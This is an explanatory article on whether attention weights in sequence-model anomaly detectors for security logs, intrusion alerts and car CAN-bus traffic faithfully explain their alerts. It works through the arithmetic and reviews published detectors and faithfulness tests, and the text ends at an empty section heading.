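# Attention weights as explanations of anomaly detections in sequence models

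## What is an attention weight, and how does a sequence model flag an anomaly?

Anomaly detection means finding the few events that do not fit in a record of mostly ordinary ones. The record may be a server log, a stream of security alerts or the readings of an industrial sensor. Order matters in all of these, so engineers often use a *sequence model*, a neural network that takes an ordered list of inputs. Many sequence models contain *attention*, a layer that gives each earlier input a number between 0 and 1, called its *attention weight*. Developers have shown these weights to analysts as the reason for an alert. For example, when the detector flags a logon, the analyst might see the earlier events that received high weights. Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether the weights can explain an alert, and much of the dispute is about what the layer computes.

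### One line of a log

Windows computers write a line to an authentication log when somebody logs on or off. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events* is a public collection of 58 days of such lines, along with other records, from the laboratory's internal network. Each authentication line holds the time, the source user and domain, the destination user and domain, the source computer, the destination computer, the authentication type, the logon type, the orientation (logon or logoff, for instance) and the outcome. Codes stand in for nearly all the names. Without its time stamp, one line runs:

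`U66@DOM1,U66@DOM1,C17693,C1966,NTLM,Network,LogOn,Success`

So user U66 logged on from computer C17693 to computer C1966 over the network, with the NTLM protocol, and it worked. Nothing in the line looks alarming, yet it is an attack. It comes from a *red team*, people whom an organisation asks to break into its own network, and Brown, Tuor and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Network Attention Mechanisms for Interpretable System Log Anomaly Detection*, used it as a case study for a detector with attention. (C17693 is also the source computer in all three sample lines that the laboratory prints from its file of red-team events.)

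Before a model can use the line, a program cuts it into *tokens*. Cutting at the commas and the @ signs gives ten: U66, DOM1, U66, DOM1, C17693, C1966, NTLM, Network, LogOn, Success. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token. New users and computers keep appearing on a real network. In *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection*, Tuor, Baerwolf and colleagues (2017) handled this by mapping all rare tokens to one shared "out of vocabulary" token. They also tried cutting the lines into single characters, which avoids the problem.

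### Recurrent networks and transformers

A *recurrent neural network* goes through the tokens in order and keeps one vector, the *hidden state*, which it rewrites at every step. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, put this in one line: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current input. After the first token of the line above, the hidden state summarises U66. After the fifth it summarises everything up to and including C17693. The function f determines how much of the old summary survives. In the version that Cho and colleagues proposed, now known as the *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), the network works out a candidate state h̃ₜ from the new token and the old state, and then mixes the two:

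hₜ = z · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) · h̃ₜ

Each component of the vector has its own z between 0 and 1, and it keeps its old content when z is near 1 and takes the candidate's when z is near 0. A second gate can exclude the old state from the candidate entirely. The older *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) works similarly, using an extra vector, the cell state, and separate gates for forgetting, writing and output. In both designs, by the time the network has processed the tenth token, any information it still holds about the first has been through nine updates.

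Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that one vector of fixed size was too small for a long sentence. Their network kept the hidden state of every source word and, for each word of the translation, computed new weights and took a weighted average of those states. With training on sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised their English-to-French score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Each weight multiplied a hidden state that summarised the surrounding words as well as the word at its position, so reading the weight as describing a single input is a simplification.

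*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *transformer*, which uses attention without recurrence. Like a recurrent network, it holds a hidden state at each position, but it computes that state directly from the other positions. Information from U66 reaches the tenth token in a single step, however long the line is, whereas in a recurrent network the number of steps grows with the distance. Nothing in an attention layer depends on order, so the transformer adds a vector that encodes position to each token's vector. When the task is to predict the next token, the layer also masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly 0.

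An input to a transformer has many attention weights, so speaking of "the" attention weight is a little misleading. Vaswani and colleagues' encoder has 6 layers, each with 8 *heads* that compute their own weights in parallel. One input therefore produces 48 full sets of weights, and somebody has to choose which to show.

### The arithmetic

Within one head, the network turns the hidden state of the position that is doing the reading into a *query* q. It turns the hidden state of each position i that it can read into a *key* kᵢ and a *value* vᵢ. All of these are vectors, and the network learns in training how to produce them. Then:

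sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

The first line takes the dot product of the query and a key (the sum of the products of their matching components) and divides it by the square root of d, the number of components. Without the division, dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. The second line applies the *softmax*, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. These numbers, αᵢ, are the attention weights. The third line uses them to take a weighted average of the values. An attention layer on top of an LSTM or GRU works the same way, commonly with the hidden states as the values and sometimes without the division.

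This example uses invented numbers and is small enough to work by hand. Suppose a model has read three tokens and the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), so d = 4 and √d = 2.

| Token | Key | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U66 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| DOM1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| C17693 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |

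The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). The rest of the network receives this vector, but usually not the weights.

Two features of the softmax are easy to miss on a dashboard. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change them. The weights also always sum to 1, even when no key is relevant, so three keys that match the query equally badly still get a third each.

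### From a prediction to an alert

To flag an anomaly, a detector needs an *anomaly score*, a number that rises as an event or sequence becomes more unusual, and a threshold above which it raises an alert. *Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025) sorts deep-learning detectors by whether training minimises forecasting error, reconstruction error or error on labelled examples.

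Forecasting detectors learn to predict the next token or event from the ones before it. The natural score is the *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. Probabilities along a line multiply, so surprisals add. Take four fields of the U66 line, with invented probabilities:

| Token observed | Probability the model gave it | Surprisal (natural log) |
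|---|---|---|
| C17693 | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| C1966 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| NTLM | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| Success | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| Sum | | 9.230 |

If U66 had used a familiar computer, destination and protocol, with probabilities of, say, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the same sum would be 1.111. C17693 alone contributes half of the actual 9.230, so the score already shows *where* the line is odd. It doesn't show which context made C17693 improbable there. C17693 could be rare for U66 or rare across the whole network. Tuor and colleagues used the average surprisal per token instead of the sum. They minimised this average in training and used it to rank lines for analysts.

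DeepLog, a widely used LSTM detector from 2017, works on whole events and applies a cruder rule. According to *Using Deep Learning to Solve Computer Security Challenges* (Choi, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a program first replaces each log message with a number for its type. The network takes a short window of these numbers, such as 22, 5, 5, 5, and ranks the types that might come next. If the actual next type is among the top *g*, the event counts as normal, and otherwise as abnormal. Masked models, a related family, hide some events in a sequence and predict them from both sides, so they can also use events that came after the one being predicted. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers, gives LogBert as an example.

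Reconstruction detectors compress their input and try to rebuild it. Training on mostly normal data makes them good at rebuilding normal data, and the score is the size of the error. This suits sensor readings, which are quantities. If a pump normally runs at a pressure near 7.2 and the detector rebuilds a reading of 9.4 as 7.2, the squared error is 2.2² = 4.84 (invented figures again). The compression doesn't require a neural network. One baseline in Tuor and colleagues' experiments summarised each user's day as 108 numbers, compressed them with principal components analysis, a classical linear method, and scored the reconstruction error.

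Classifiers learn from sequences already labeled as normal or anomalous, and they output one verdict or probability for a whole sequence. One example is LogRobust, which *Leveraging Log Instructions in Log-based Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes as an LSTM with attention added. Forecasting detectors produce a surprisal for every token or event, which an analyst can inspect, but the only readily available per-event numbers in these classifiers are the attention weights.

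Recurrent and transformer detectors both remain in use. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) lists 42 deep-learning techniques, of which 13 are recurrent and 11 are transformers. More recent work adapts large language models, and the results depend heavily on how they are adapted. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. DeepSeek-7B averaged 99.2 over three datasets after training on earlier logs, while a model prompted without examples averaged 57.6.

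### The data, and why labels are scarce

Researchers keep reusing datasets from a few sources. Besides the authentication logs already mentioned, these include system logs, for which the standard datasets are HDFS and BGL. HDFS records what happened to each block of data in a Hadoop file system, with one label for each block's sequence of events. Choi and colleagues count 11,197,954 events of 29 types over 575,139 blocks, or about 19 events per block. BGL holds messages from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, each with its own label. Li and colleagues still tested on both in 2026, along with Thunderbird, a dataset from another supercomputer.

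Unlike logs, intrusion alerts cover only events that another program has already flagged as suspicious, and the model must find the alerts, or runs of alerts, that need investigating. Industrial sensor data are series of measurements from plant equipment. One detector in the review by Ma and colleagues used telemetry from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed.

Attacks are extremely rare in realistic security data. The test portion that Tuor and colleagues used has 385 attack events among 918 million, or about one in 2.4 million. They knew of those 385 only because a red team had caused them, and they reserved the labels for evaluation. Only the authentication events in that collection are labelled, according to FKIE-CAD's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, an entry in a catalogue of security datasets. FKIE-CAD lists no labels and no known attacks for a later Los Alamos collection,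 which covers about 90 days. Organisations seldom release such records because it is hard to protect security and privacy and still leave the data useful, as Turcotte, Kent and Hash (2017) explain in *Unified Host and Network Data Set*. Labels from one system may also help little on another, where the users, machines and message formats differ.

This is why so many detectors learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it. It also limits what an alert from such a detector can mean. A high surprisal means the model gave the event a low probability. An administrator's first logon from a new laptop is also improbable, and new laptops are far more common than intruders. A detector that flagged one event in a thousand would raise 918,000 alerts on that test portion, for at most 385 attacks.

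Those alerts go to the analysts of a *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that reviews an organisation's security alerts and decides which to close and which to investigate. For the U66 line, an analyst needs to know which event, and which field of it, pushed the score over the threshold. Surprisal can be used to identify these if the detector works by forecasting. The analyst also needs to know which *context events*, the earlier events the model read when it judged this one, the score depended on. If the score depended on a failed logon from C17693 a minute before, the analyst can investigate that logon next. Researchers distinguish an explanation's *faithfulness*, whether it correctly identifies what the score depended on, from its *plausibility*, whether it looks right to the person reading it. The analyst also needs to know whether each context event raised or lowered the score,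 because an earlier logon by U66 from C17693 could have made the new one *less* surprising. An attention weight is never negative, so on its own it cannot show the direction of the effect.

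## How have attention weights been presented as explanations of detections?

By 2018, LSTM detectors could find intrusions well, but critics called deep-learning models black boxes, and analysts had little information beyond a score. Brown and colleagues proposed using attention to address this. They wrote that attention, unlike other parts of a neural network, allows "an immediate view into what factors are affecting model decisions". Papers on later detectors have made similar claims but seldom tested them.

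### Attention over the fields of a logon

Brown and colleagues' detector predicts each token of an authentication line from the tokens before it and adds up the surprisals to score the line. When the tokens are whole fields, it also subtracts the user's average score for the day, since a rare user name would otherwise raise the score of every line from that user. They trained on day 7 of the Los Alamos logs and tested on day 8. Excluding lines from machine accounts, each day has over seven million lines, with 1 red-team event on day 7 and 261 on day 8. They did no tuning, to imitate a quick deployment, and trained each model five times from different random starting points.

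They built five versions of the attention layer, which differ mainly in the query. In all five, the keys and values come from the LSTM's hidden states. In the tiered version, a second LSTM reads a summary of each of a user's successive lines, so earlier lines can affect the current line's score. The summary normally includes a plain average of the line's hidden states, which attention replaces with a weighted average.

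| Version | Query | Mean AUC, fields as tokens | Mean AUC, characters as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | none | 0.968 | 0.965 |
| Fixed | One learned vector for every prediction | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| Syntax | One learned vector for each position in the line | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| Semantic 1 | Computed from the current hidden state | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Semantic 2 | A part of the LSTM's output, set aside as the query | 0.973 | 0.972 |
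| Tiered, no attention | none | 0.984 | 0.977 |
| Tiered, with attention | Computed from the line's last hidden state | 0.985 | 0.982 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random red-team event scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. With fields as tokens, attention raised the plain model's AUC by 0.004 to 0.007, while that model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.005 across runs. A model without attention that read the line in both directions reached 0.976. In the tiered models, the gain from attention was close to zero. When those models read the line in both directions, attention changed the mean AUC from 0.987 to 0.988 for fields and from 0.992 to 0.991 for characters. Attention therefore had to be justified by its interpretability.

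### What the weights looked like

Brown and colleagues first averaged the weights over a day of predictions. In the fixed version, the source user, destination domain and source computer received the most weight. The syntax version put most of its weight on the source user when it predicted the source computer. This is intuitive, as they noted, because people tend to log on from their own machines. Both semantic versions weighted the source user and source computer heavily. Semantic 1 also gave a lot of weight to the authentication type, and Semantic 2 to the destination user and destination computer.

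These four versions detect attacks about equally well, yet their average weights point to different fields. An analyst using Semantic 1 would conclude that the authentication type matters, while one using Semantic 2 would conclude that the destination does. Even if both are right about their own networks, neither has learned much about attacks. The fixed version is also limited because its query never changes, so a hidden state gets the same score whatever the network is about to predict. If one field's state has twice the weight of another's for one prediction, it has twice the weight for every later prediction on that line.

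They then printed the weights for individual lines. With fields as tokens, they showed two lines, each picked at random. One is the U66 attack, and the other is an ordinary line in which user U22 logs off, with C586 as both source and destination computer. Each column below holds the weights that a semantic version used to predict one field.

| Hidden state after reading | U66: source computer | U66: destination computer | U66: authentication type | U22: source computer | U22: destination computer | U22: authentication type |
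|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Source user | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Source domain | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Destination user | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Destination domain | | 0.49 | 0.29 | | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Source computer | | | 0.40 | | | 0.24 |

The network got the source computer wrong on both lines, with low confidence. On the U22 line, after reading C586 as the source computer, it correctly predicted C586 as the destination with very high probability. On the U66 line, its best guess for the destination computer was "Kerberos", which is an authentication protocol, not a computer. Brown and colleagues pointed to the weight of 0.49 on the state that had just read the destination domain, DOM1, and noted that DOM1 is very common in these logs. They also suggested that each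 field might need its own vocabulary, so that the network could not predict a protocol where a computer belongs. This suggestion is sensible, but it is based on the wrong guess and would be equally well supported without the attention weights.

The table also has no weight for the source computer, C17693, in the column for the destination computer, although C17693 is the last token the network reads before making that prediction. The newest hidden state goes straight into the prediction alongside the output of the attention layer, and attention covers only the older states. Half of the numbers that enter the prediction therefore carry no attention weight. C17693 may well be what made C1966 so improbable as a destination, but the attention weights could not show this.

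With characters as tokens, the results were stranger. Brown and colleagues printed a second red-team line, and for the characters of the destination computer the largest weight fell on the comma just before the source computer. The second largest fell on the comma just before the destination computer. Later in the same line the network was almost certain that the next character would be K, presumably the start of Kerberos, and the actual character was N. The weights there again favoured the commas. Every line has its commas in the same order, so a comma cannot be what was odd about this one. They offered two guesses: the network might use commas to keep track of its position, or it might store a summary of each field in the hidden state at the comma that follows. If the second is right, a weight on a comma stands for a whole field, and an analyst who sees a highlighted comma has no way to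 know it. (Weight also collects on delimiters in other models, for reasons that come up later.)

In the tiered models, nearly all the attention weight (close to 1.0) went to the second-to-last hidden state, from which the network predicts success or failure. In the bidirectional version, all of it went to the first state, where the backward pass finishes. At both positions, an LSTM has processed most or all of the line. The attention layer had in effect learned to select a single summary of the line, so its weights don't show which field mattered. Brown and colleagues concluded that the tiered models did not need the shortcuts that attention provides.

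Their evidence for these readings is the daily averages and three lines. They did not check any of the readings by changing an input and measuring the effect on the score.

### Weights that come before the event

One limit on these explanations follows from the equations alone. Take the prediction of token xₜ, and write hᵢ for the hidden state after token i. For Semantic 1, the equations of Brown and colleagues amount to this, where the W's are learned matrices and b is a learned vector:

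q = tanh(hₜ₋₁ W₁)

αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ), with kᵢ = tanh(hᵢ W₂) and i running up to t − 2

a = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

p = softmax([hₜ₋₁, a] W₃ + b)

surprisal = −ln p(xₜ)

The first four lines use only hidden states up to hₜ₋₁, which depend only on the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁. The observed token xₜ appears only in the last line, where it selects the entry of p that counts towards the score, so the attention weights do not depend on xₜ. The same is true of the other versions of the query, because the fixed and syntax queries are constants and the Semantic 2 query is part of hₜ₋₁.

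If U66 had logged on from C17693 to C17693, the same-machine pattern in the U22 line, the weights for the destination computer would have been exactly those in the table, including the 0.49 on DOM1. Only the score would have changed. For example, if the network gave C17693 a probability of 0.6 and C1966, the actual destination, a probability of 0.05 (invented figures), the surprisal would be 0.51 for C17693 and 3.00 for C1966. The weights are the same for both destinations, so they can't fully explain why one is anomalous.

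The weights can still describe how the network arrived at its forecast, which is part of an explanation because an event is surprising only relative to what the network expected. But the forecast assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the same set of weights is used for all of them. Explaining why C1966 in particular got such a low probability requires knowing how that probability would change if an earlier field were different, and the weights don't show this.

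The argument applies to one prediction at a time. Reading an odd token changes the network's hidden state, which can change the weights for later fields. In predicting the authentication type, the network gave the source computer a weight of 0.40 on the U66 line, against 0.24 on the U22 line. The unfamiliar C17693 may have caused the difference, or lines may simply vary that much, and one line of each kind is not enough to decide. Either way, the weight was used to predict the authentication type, so it doesn't explain the surprise that C17693 had already caused.

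### From fields to surrounding events

Attention over the fields of a single line cannot point an analyst to context events. *DeepEAD* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead applies attention to the events around the line. For each event in the Los Alamos logs, the detector collects the ten events before it and the ten after it that had the same destination computer, within 24 hours. It predicts the middle event's type without reading that event, and flags anomalies by the same top-ranked rule as DeepLog.

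They also objected to attention over hidden states, since each of those combines many inputs. In *DeepEAD*, each weight multiplies the vector for one attribute of one event, such as the logon type of the third event before. Four attributes and twenty events make 80 weights, which sum to 1. Adding up an event's four weights gives a weight for the event. Wang and colleagues called this one-to-one explainability. (They took the idea of weighting events directly from DeepCASE, an earlier detector that does so for whole events.)

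The weights map to events more cleanly than in an LSTM with attention, though not quite one-to-one. A transformer first compresses all twenty events into a single vector, from which the network computes the 80 weights. An event with a weight near zero can therefore still change the prediction by changing the weights on the others. The vocabulary is also much poorer than in the 2018 detector. Wang and colleagues removed all users, domains and computers to cope with unseen names, and kept the authentication type, logon type, orientation and outcome. An analyst can learn that a successful network logon nearby had a high weight, but has to check the raw log to see whose it was.

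The timing argument still applies, even though half of the context now comes after the event in question, because the network never receives that event as input. The 80 attention weights are therefore the same whatever the event was. An optional second stage uses confirmed alerts to train extra layers that output "anomaly" or "normal" directly. When Wang and colleagues trained on the first 12 days and tested on the next 18, this stage raised AUC from 0.939 to 0.958. But they froze the part of the network that produces the attention weights, so an analyst who uses the second stage sees weights learned for predicting event types next to a verdict from layers trained afterwards.

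The detector lost little accuracy. On the split of days 7 and 8, *DeepEAD* reached 0.971, which Wang and colleagues compared with values between 0.975 and 0.980 for the fixed, syntax and semantic versions from 2018. Those 2018 values are the best of five runs, and their means are between 0.972 and 0.975, so the real difference is smaller than in that comparison.

As evidence that the attention weights are explanatory, Wang and colleagues offered two heatmaps and the average weights over the test days. On average, the events nearest the target had the highest weights, which they took as agreement with their assumption that nearby events are more relevant. But in the only heatmap of an anomaly, the highest weights were on the fourth and fifth events before the target and the fifth and sixth after it. They suggested that a repeated pattern of logons and logoffs around the target may have caused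 this. They could easily have checked by deleting the repeats and running the detector again, but they report no such run and no other test of faithfulness. They credit *DeepEAD* with explainability in their results table because of how the network is built.

### Classifiers that read the whole sequence

A classifier that reads the suspicious event along with its context escapes the timing argument. Sajib, Mia and colleagues (2026), in *CANGuard*, describe one for cars, whose components exchange messages over a shared line called the CAN bus. The detector reads a window of consecutive messages and classifies the last of them as normal, as a flood of messages or as one of four kinds of spoofing. Convolutional layers come first, followed by GRU layers that read in both directions and then by attention, which gives each position a score:

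eₜ = tanh(Wₐ hₜ + bₐ)

As usual, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the final layers receive only the weighted average of the hidden states. The network has no separate query because it makes a single decision per window. Every hidden state hₜ can reflect the message being classified, so the weights can differ between an attack and a harmless message at the same position. In principle, the weights could highlight what revealed the attack.

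A high weight at one position does not identify a single message, because the convolutional layers have already merged neighbouring messages and the bidirectional GRU gives each hₜ information from the whole window. The tanh also keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times as large as another. With ten positions, the largest possible weight is 0.45, even for an obvious attack. How concentrated a heatmap looks therefore depends partly on design choices such as the tanh.

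Sajib and colleagues show such a heatmap and say that attention provides interpretable importance scores. In their ablation, they retrained the detector without some of its parts and measured only detection, where attention raised accuracy from 0.9986 to 0.9989. They also ran SHAP, which estimates how much each input moved the output, and found that the fifth and sixth data bytes of a message mattered most. Because attention scored positions in time rather than bytes, the SHAP result can neither confirm nor contradict the attention scores. They do not list a test of the attention weights among their contributions.

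Other recent papers on intrusion detection make larger claims. In *Attention Augmented GNN RNN-Attention Models for Advanced Cybersecurity Intrusion Detection*, Biradar, Shah and Naik (2025) combined a graph network, an LSTM and four-head attention, and trained the model on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic. They report that attention peaks during the traffic surge of a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target. They also report that it spreads over many connection attempts during port scans and stays high during the transfer of stolen data. They say these patterns give analysts "interpretable evidence for incident investigation and response".

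The patterns are plausible because they match what anybody who knows these attacks would expect. But this match does not show that the classifier relied on the surge, since a plot of packets per second would peak then too. It is also unclear what the curve shows, because four heads over 50 time steps produce 4 × 50 × 50 = 10,000 weights per sequence, and Biradar and colleagues do not describe how they reduced these to one value per step. Their ablation found an accuracy of 97.5% with attention and 95.8% without it. This supports using attention in a detector, but a layer can improve accuracy without its weights correctly explaining any decision, and Biradar and colleagues did not test the weights for faithfulness.

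They also suggest raising an alert only when attention weights exceed a threshold. The softmax rules this out, or at least makes it risky, because it forces the weights to sum to 1. A flood that fills the whole window evenly may leave each of the 50 steps with a weight of only about 0.02, while a single harmless blip in a quiet window could get far more.

Some papers repeat such claims from earlier work. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), on security for networked medical devices, cites an earlier GRU detector as evidence that attention concentrates on a DDoS burst lasting less than a second. Dissanayake and Thayasivam (2025), in *Attack-Specialized Deep Learning with Ensemble Fusion for Network Anomaly Detection*, compare the attention layer to a focusing lens that directs their model to the inputs most indicative of a threat. They do not report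 the attention weights, and all their experiments measure detection.

### A chatbot that reports attention

Transformers have many attention heads, and one way to avoid choosing among them is to average their weights. In *AnomalyExplainerBot*, Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa-base, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, to classify HDFS logs, and connected it to a chatbot. An analyst uploads a log file, the classifier marks the anomalies, and GPT-4o writes up the result. For the explanation, a program averages the attention that each token receives over all positions, heads and layers, and lists the tokens with the highest averages. It also lists the heads whose weights are concentrated on the fewest tokens.

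Averaging weights across heads can hide what an analyst would want to see. Suppose that one head gives a suspicious block address a weight of 0.90, while the other 143 heads give it 0.01 each. The address averages 0.016. A word that gets 0.05 from every head has an average about three times as high, though no head gives that word a high weight. If the block address was decisive, the averages would not show it.

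Balasubramanian and colleagues knew that attention can concentrate on tokens without content, much as the 2018 detector gave high weights to commas. Their program prints a warning when a head gives too much weight to the markers that open and close a text, but the warning does not change the ranking of the other tokens. The interface has a second tab for Captum, a library of attribution methods that work from gradients or from changes to the input. Attention and attribution scores were therefore both available for the same alert. Comparing them would have been a natural check, but Balasubramanian and colleagues report no comparison.

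Thirteen people tried the system and answered a survey about it. One was a security analyst, and most of the rest were developers, engineers, administrators or students. Ten found the chatbot easy or very easy to use, and seven somewhat trusted its predictions. Seven did not use the visualisations or did not find them useful, partly because the displays timed out or showed raw HTML, while four found them very useful. Participants most valued the suggested actions and the stated reasons for the anomaly, both of which a language model wrote in prose. A survey like this can measure whether an explanation is usable and plausible, but the participants could not have known whether the classifier had relied on the highlighted tokens, and no experiment in the study tested this.

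### Removing the top event

In *Walk the Talk*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained four log detectors with attention, including LogRobust, on the Thunderbird logs. After each detection, they deleted the event with the highest attention weight, ran the detector again and recorded whether its confidence went up or down. They call the share of cases in which the deleted event had supported the verdict the support rate. It averaged 61.31% over the four detectors, ranging from 40.42% for NeuralLog to 71.37% for LogRobust.

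He and colleagues don't make clear whether they counted a rise or a fall in confidence as support for the verdict. They define a rise after the top event is deleted as a sign that the event supported the verdict, which seems backwards. Elsewhere they train their own detector, FaithLog, to become less confident when the top event is deleted, and they count that as success. If they counted falls, the top event worked against the verdict or made no difference in about 39% of cases. If they counted rises, it worked against the verdict in about 61%. Both figures are bad for a display that presents this event as the reason for the alert. It is harder to judge how bad they are, because the paper gives no support rate for deleting a random event.

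They also checked how often the event with the highest weight was the root cause of the failure. The four detectors averaged 13.70% on Thunderbird, about 38% on BGL and about 48% on logs from an industrial system. A miss does not prove that the weights are unfaithful, because a detector might recognise a failure from a later symptom, such as a burst of timeouts, and put its weight on the timeouts. The weights would then describe the detector accurately but would not help anyone find the cause.

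FaithLog did better on both measures, with support rates between 82.74% and 88.58% on the three datasets. Its training rewarded almost exactly what the support rate measures, so the result shows that developers can train a detector to lose confidence when its top event disappears. It is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful in ways that training did not target.

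## What makes an explanation faithful, and how can that be tested?

*Walk the Talk* tested explanations by deleting an event and rerunning the detector. Other tests change the attention weights themselves or compare them with another set of scores. These tests measure different things, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Suppose a detector reads the hour of events before the U66 logon and gives the logon an anomaly score of 9.2 (all figures invented). One display highlights a failed logon from C17693 a minute earlier. Analysts would find this convincing, because failed logons can mean that somebody is guessing passwords. But when a developer deletes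 the failed logon and reruns the detector, the score falls only to 9.1. Another display highlights a routine logoff by a different user on a different computer, and deleting that event lowers the score to 3.0. The failed logon is therefore a plausible explanation but not a faithful one, while the logoff is faithful but implausible. Analysts would need to see the logoff to learn that the detector relies on an event that seems irrelevant.

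Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An analyst who closes an alert because of a highlighted event is in a similar position.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should be kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. Measuring whether users make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. These highlights would help users make better decisions but reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. Comparisons with expert labels, such as the root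 causes in *Walk the Talk*, also rely on human judgement, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. A claim that a network is explainable by design, as with *DeepEAD*, still needs testing.

### Two ways to remove an event

Most tests remove something and measure the effect, and even in a tiny model there is more than one way to do this. Suppose that an attention layer reads three earlier events, A, B and C, and that a linear output turns the result into a score. Each value vector then affects the score through a single number, its projection on the output, uᵢ. The score is the weighted sum of these projections:

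score = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.1 × (−2.0) = 0.47

One removal rule sets an event's term to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, which changes the score by −αᵢuᵢ. Another deletes the event and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, as a softmax would if the other events' attention logits stayed the same. For example, without event A, the remaining terms add up to 0.40 and the remaining weights to 0.3, so the new score is 0.40 / 0.3 = 1.33.

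| Event | Attention weight | Projection | Weight × projection | Change on zeroing the term | Change on deleting and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.07 | +0.86 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.63 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.27 |

B matters most and A hardly matters under zeroing, but A matters most under deletion. The two rules also give opposite signs for A's effect on the score. The results differ because zeroing compares A's projection of 0.1 with 0, while deletion compares it with 1.33, the weighted average of the other two. Since 0.1 is slightly above 0 and far below 1.33, A adds a little to the sum but lowers the average.

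Both rules are valid. Zeroing measures what a term contributed to the sum, while deletion estimates what the score would have been if the event had never happened. The analyst usually wants to know what the score would have been, but in a real detector rescaling only approximates this, because deleting an event also changes the hidden states that summarise it, and therefore the queries, keys and values at other positions.

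Huang and Chan (2026) make a related distinction for large language models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They blank out input tokens, then either keep the attention weights from the original input or let the model recompute them. Keeping the original weights resembles zeroing. Recomputing them resembles deletion, though less closely, because the blanked token stays in the sequence and can still receive weight.

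### Comparing attention with other scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of importance. *Leave-one-out* removes each input in turn and records how much the output changes. For a classifier, they measured this change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For an anomaly score s, the equivalent is |s(x) − s(x without input t)|. The other measure is the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in an input. They computed it with the attention weights held fixed and ignored its sign.

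They then checked whether attention ranks the inputs in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and values near 0 mean no relation. In the example, attention ranks the events A, B, C. Deletion gives the same order, so τ = 1. Zeroing gives B, C, A, which agrees on one pair and disagrees on two, so τ = −0.33. The gradient with respect to each projection, at fixed weights, is the attention weight itself, so τ is 1 whatever the values are. Real networks have other layers between the input and the values, so τ need not be 1 for gradients with respect to the input. The same attention weights can therefore appear faithful or unfaithful depending on which measure the tester picks.

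Jain and Wallace argued that if attention keeps disagreeing with several reasonable measures, people should hesitate to rely on it, though they did not treat either of their two measures as the truth. They also conceded that nobody knows how high τ should be, and that irrelevant inputs can lower it by adding noise. This noise could be severe in log data, because if 10 events in a window of 200 matter, 17,955 of the 19,900 pairs consist of two irrelevant events.

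### Removing everything the explanation highlights

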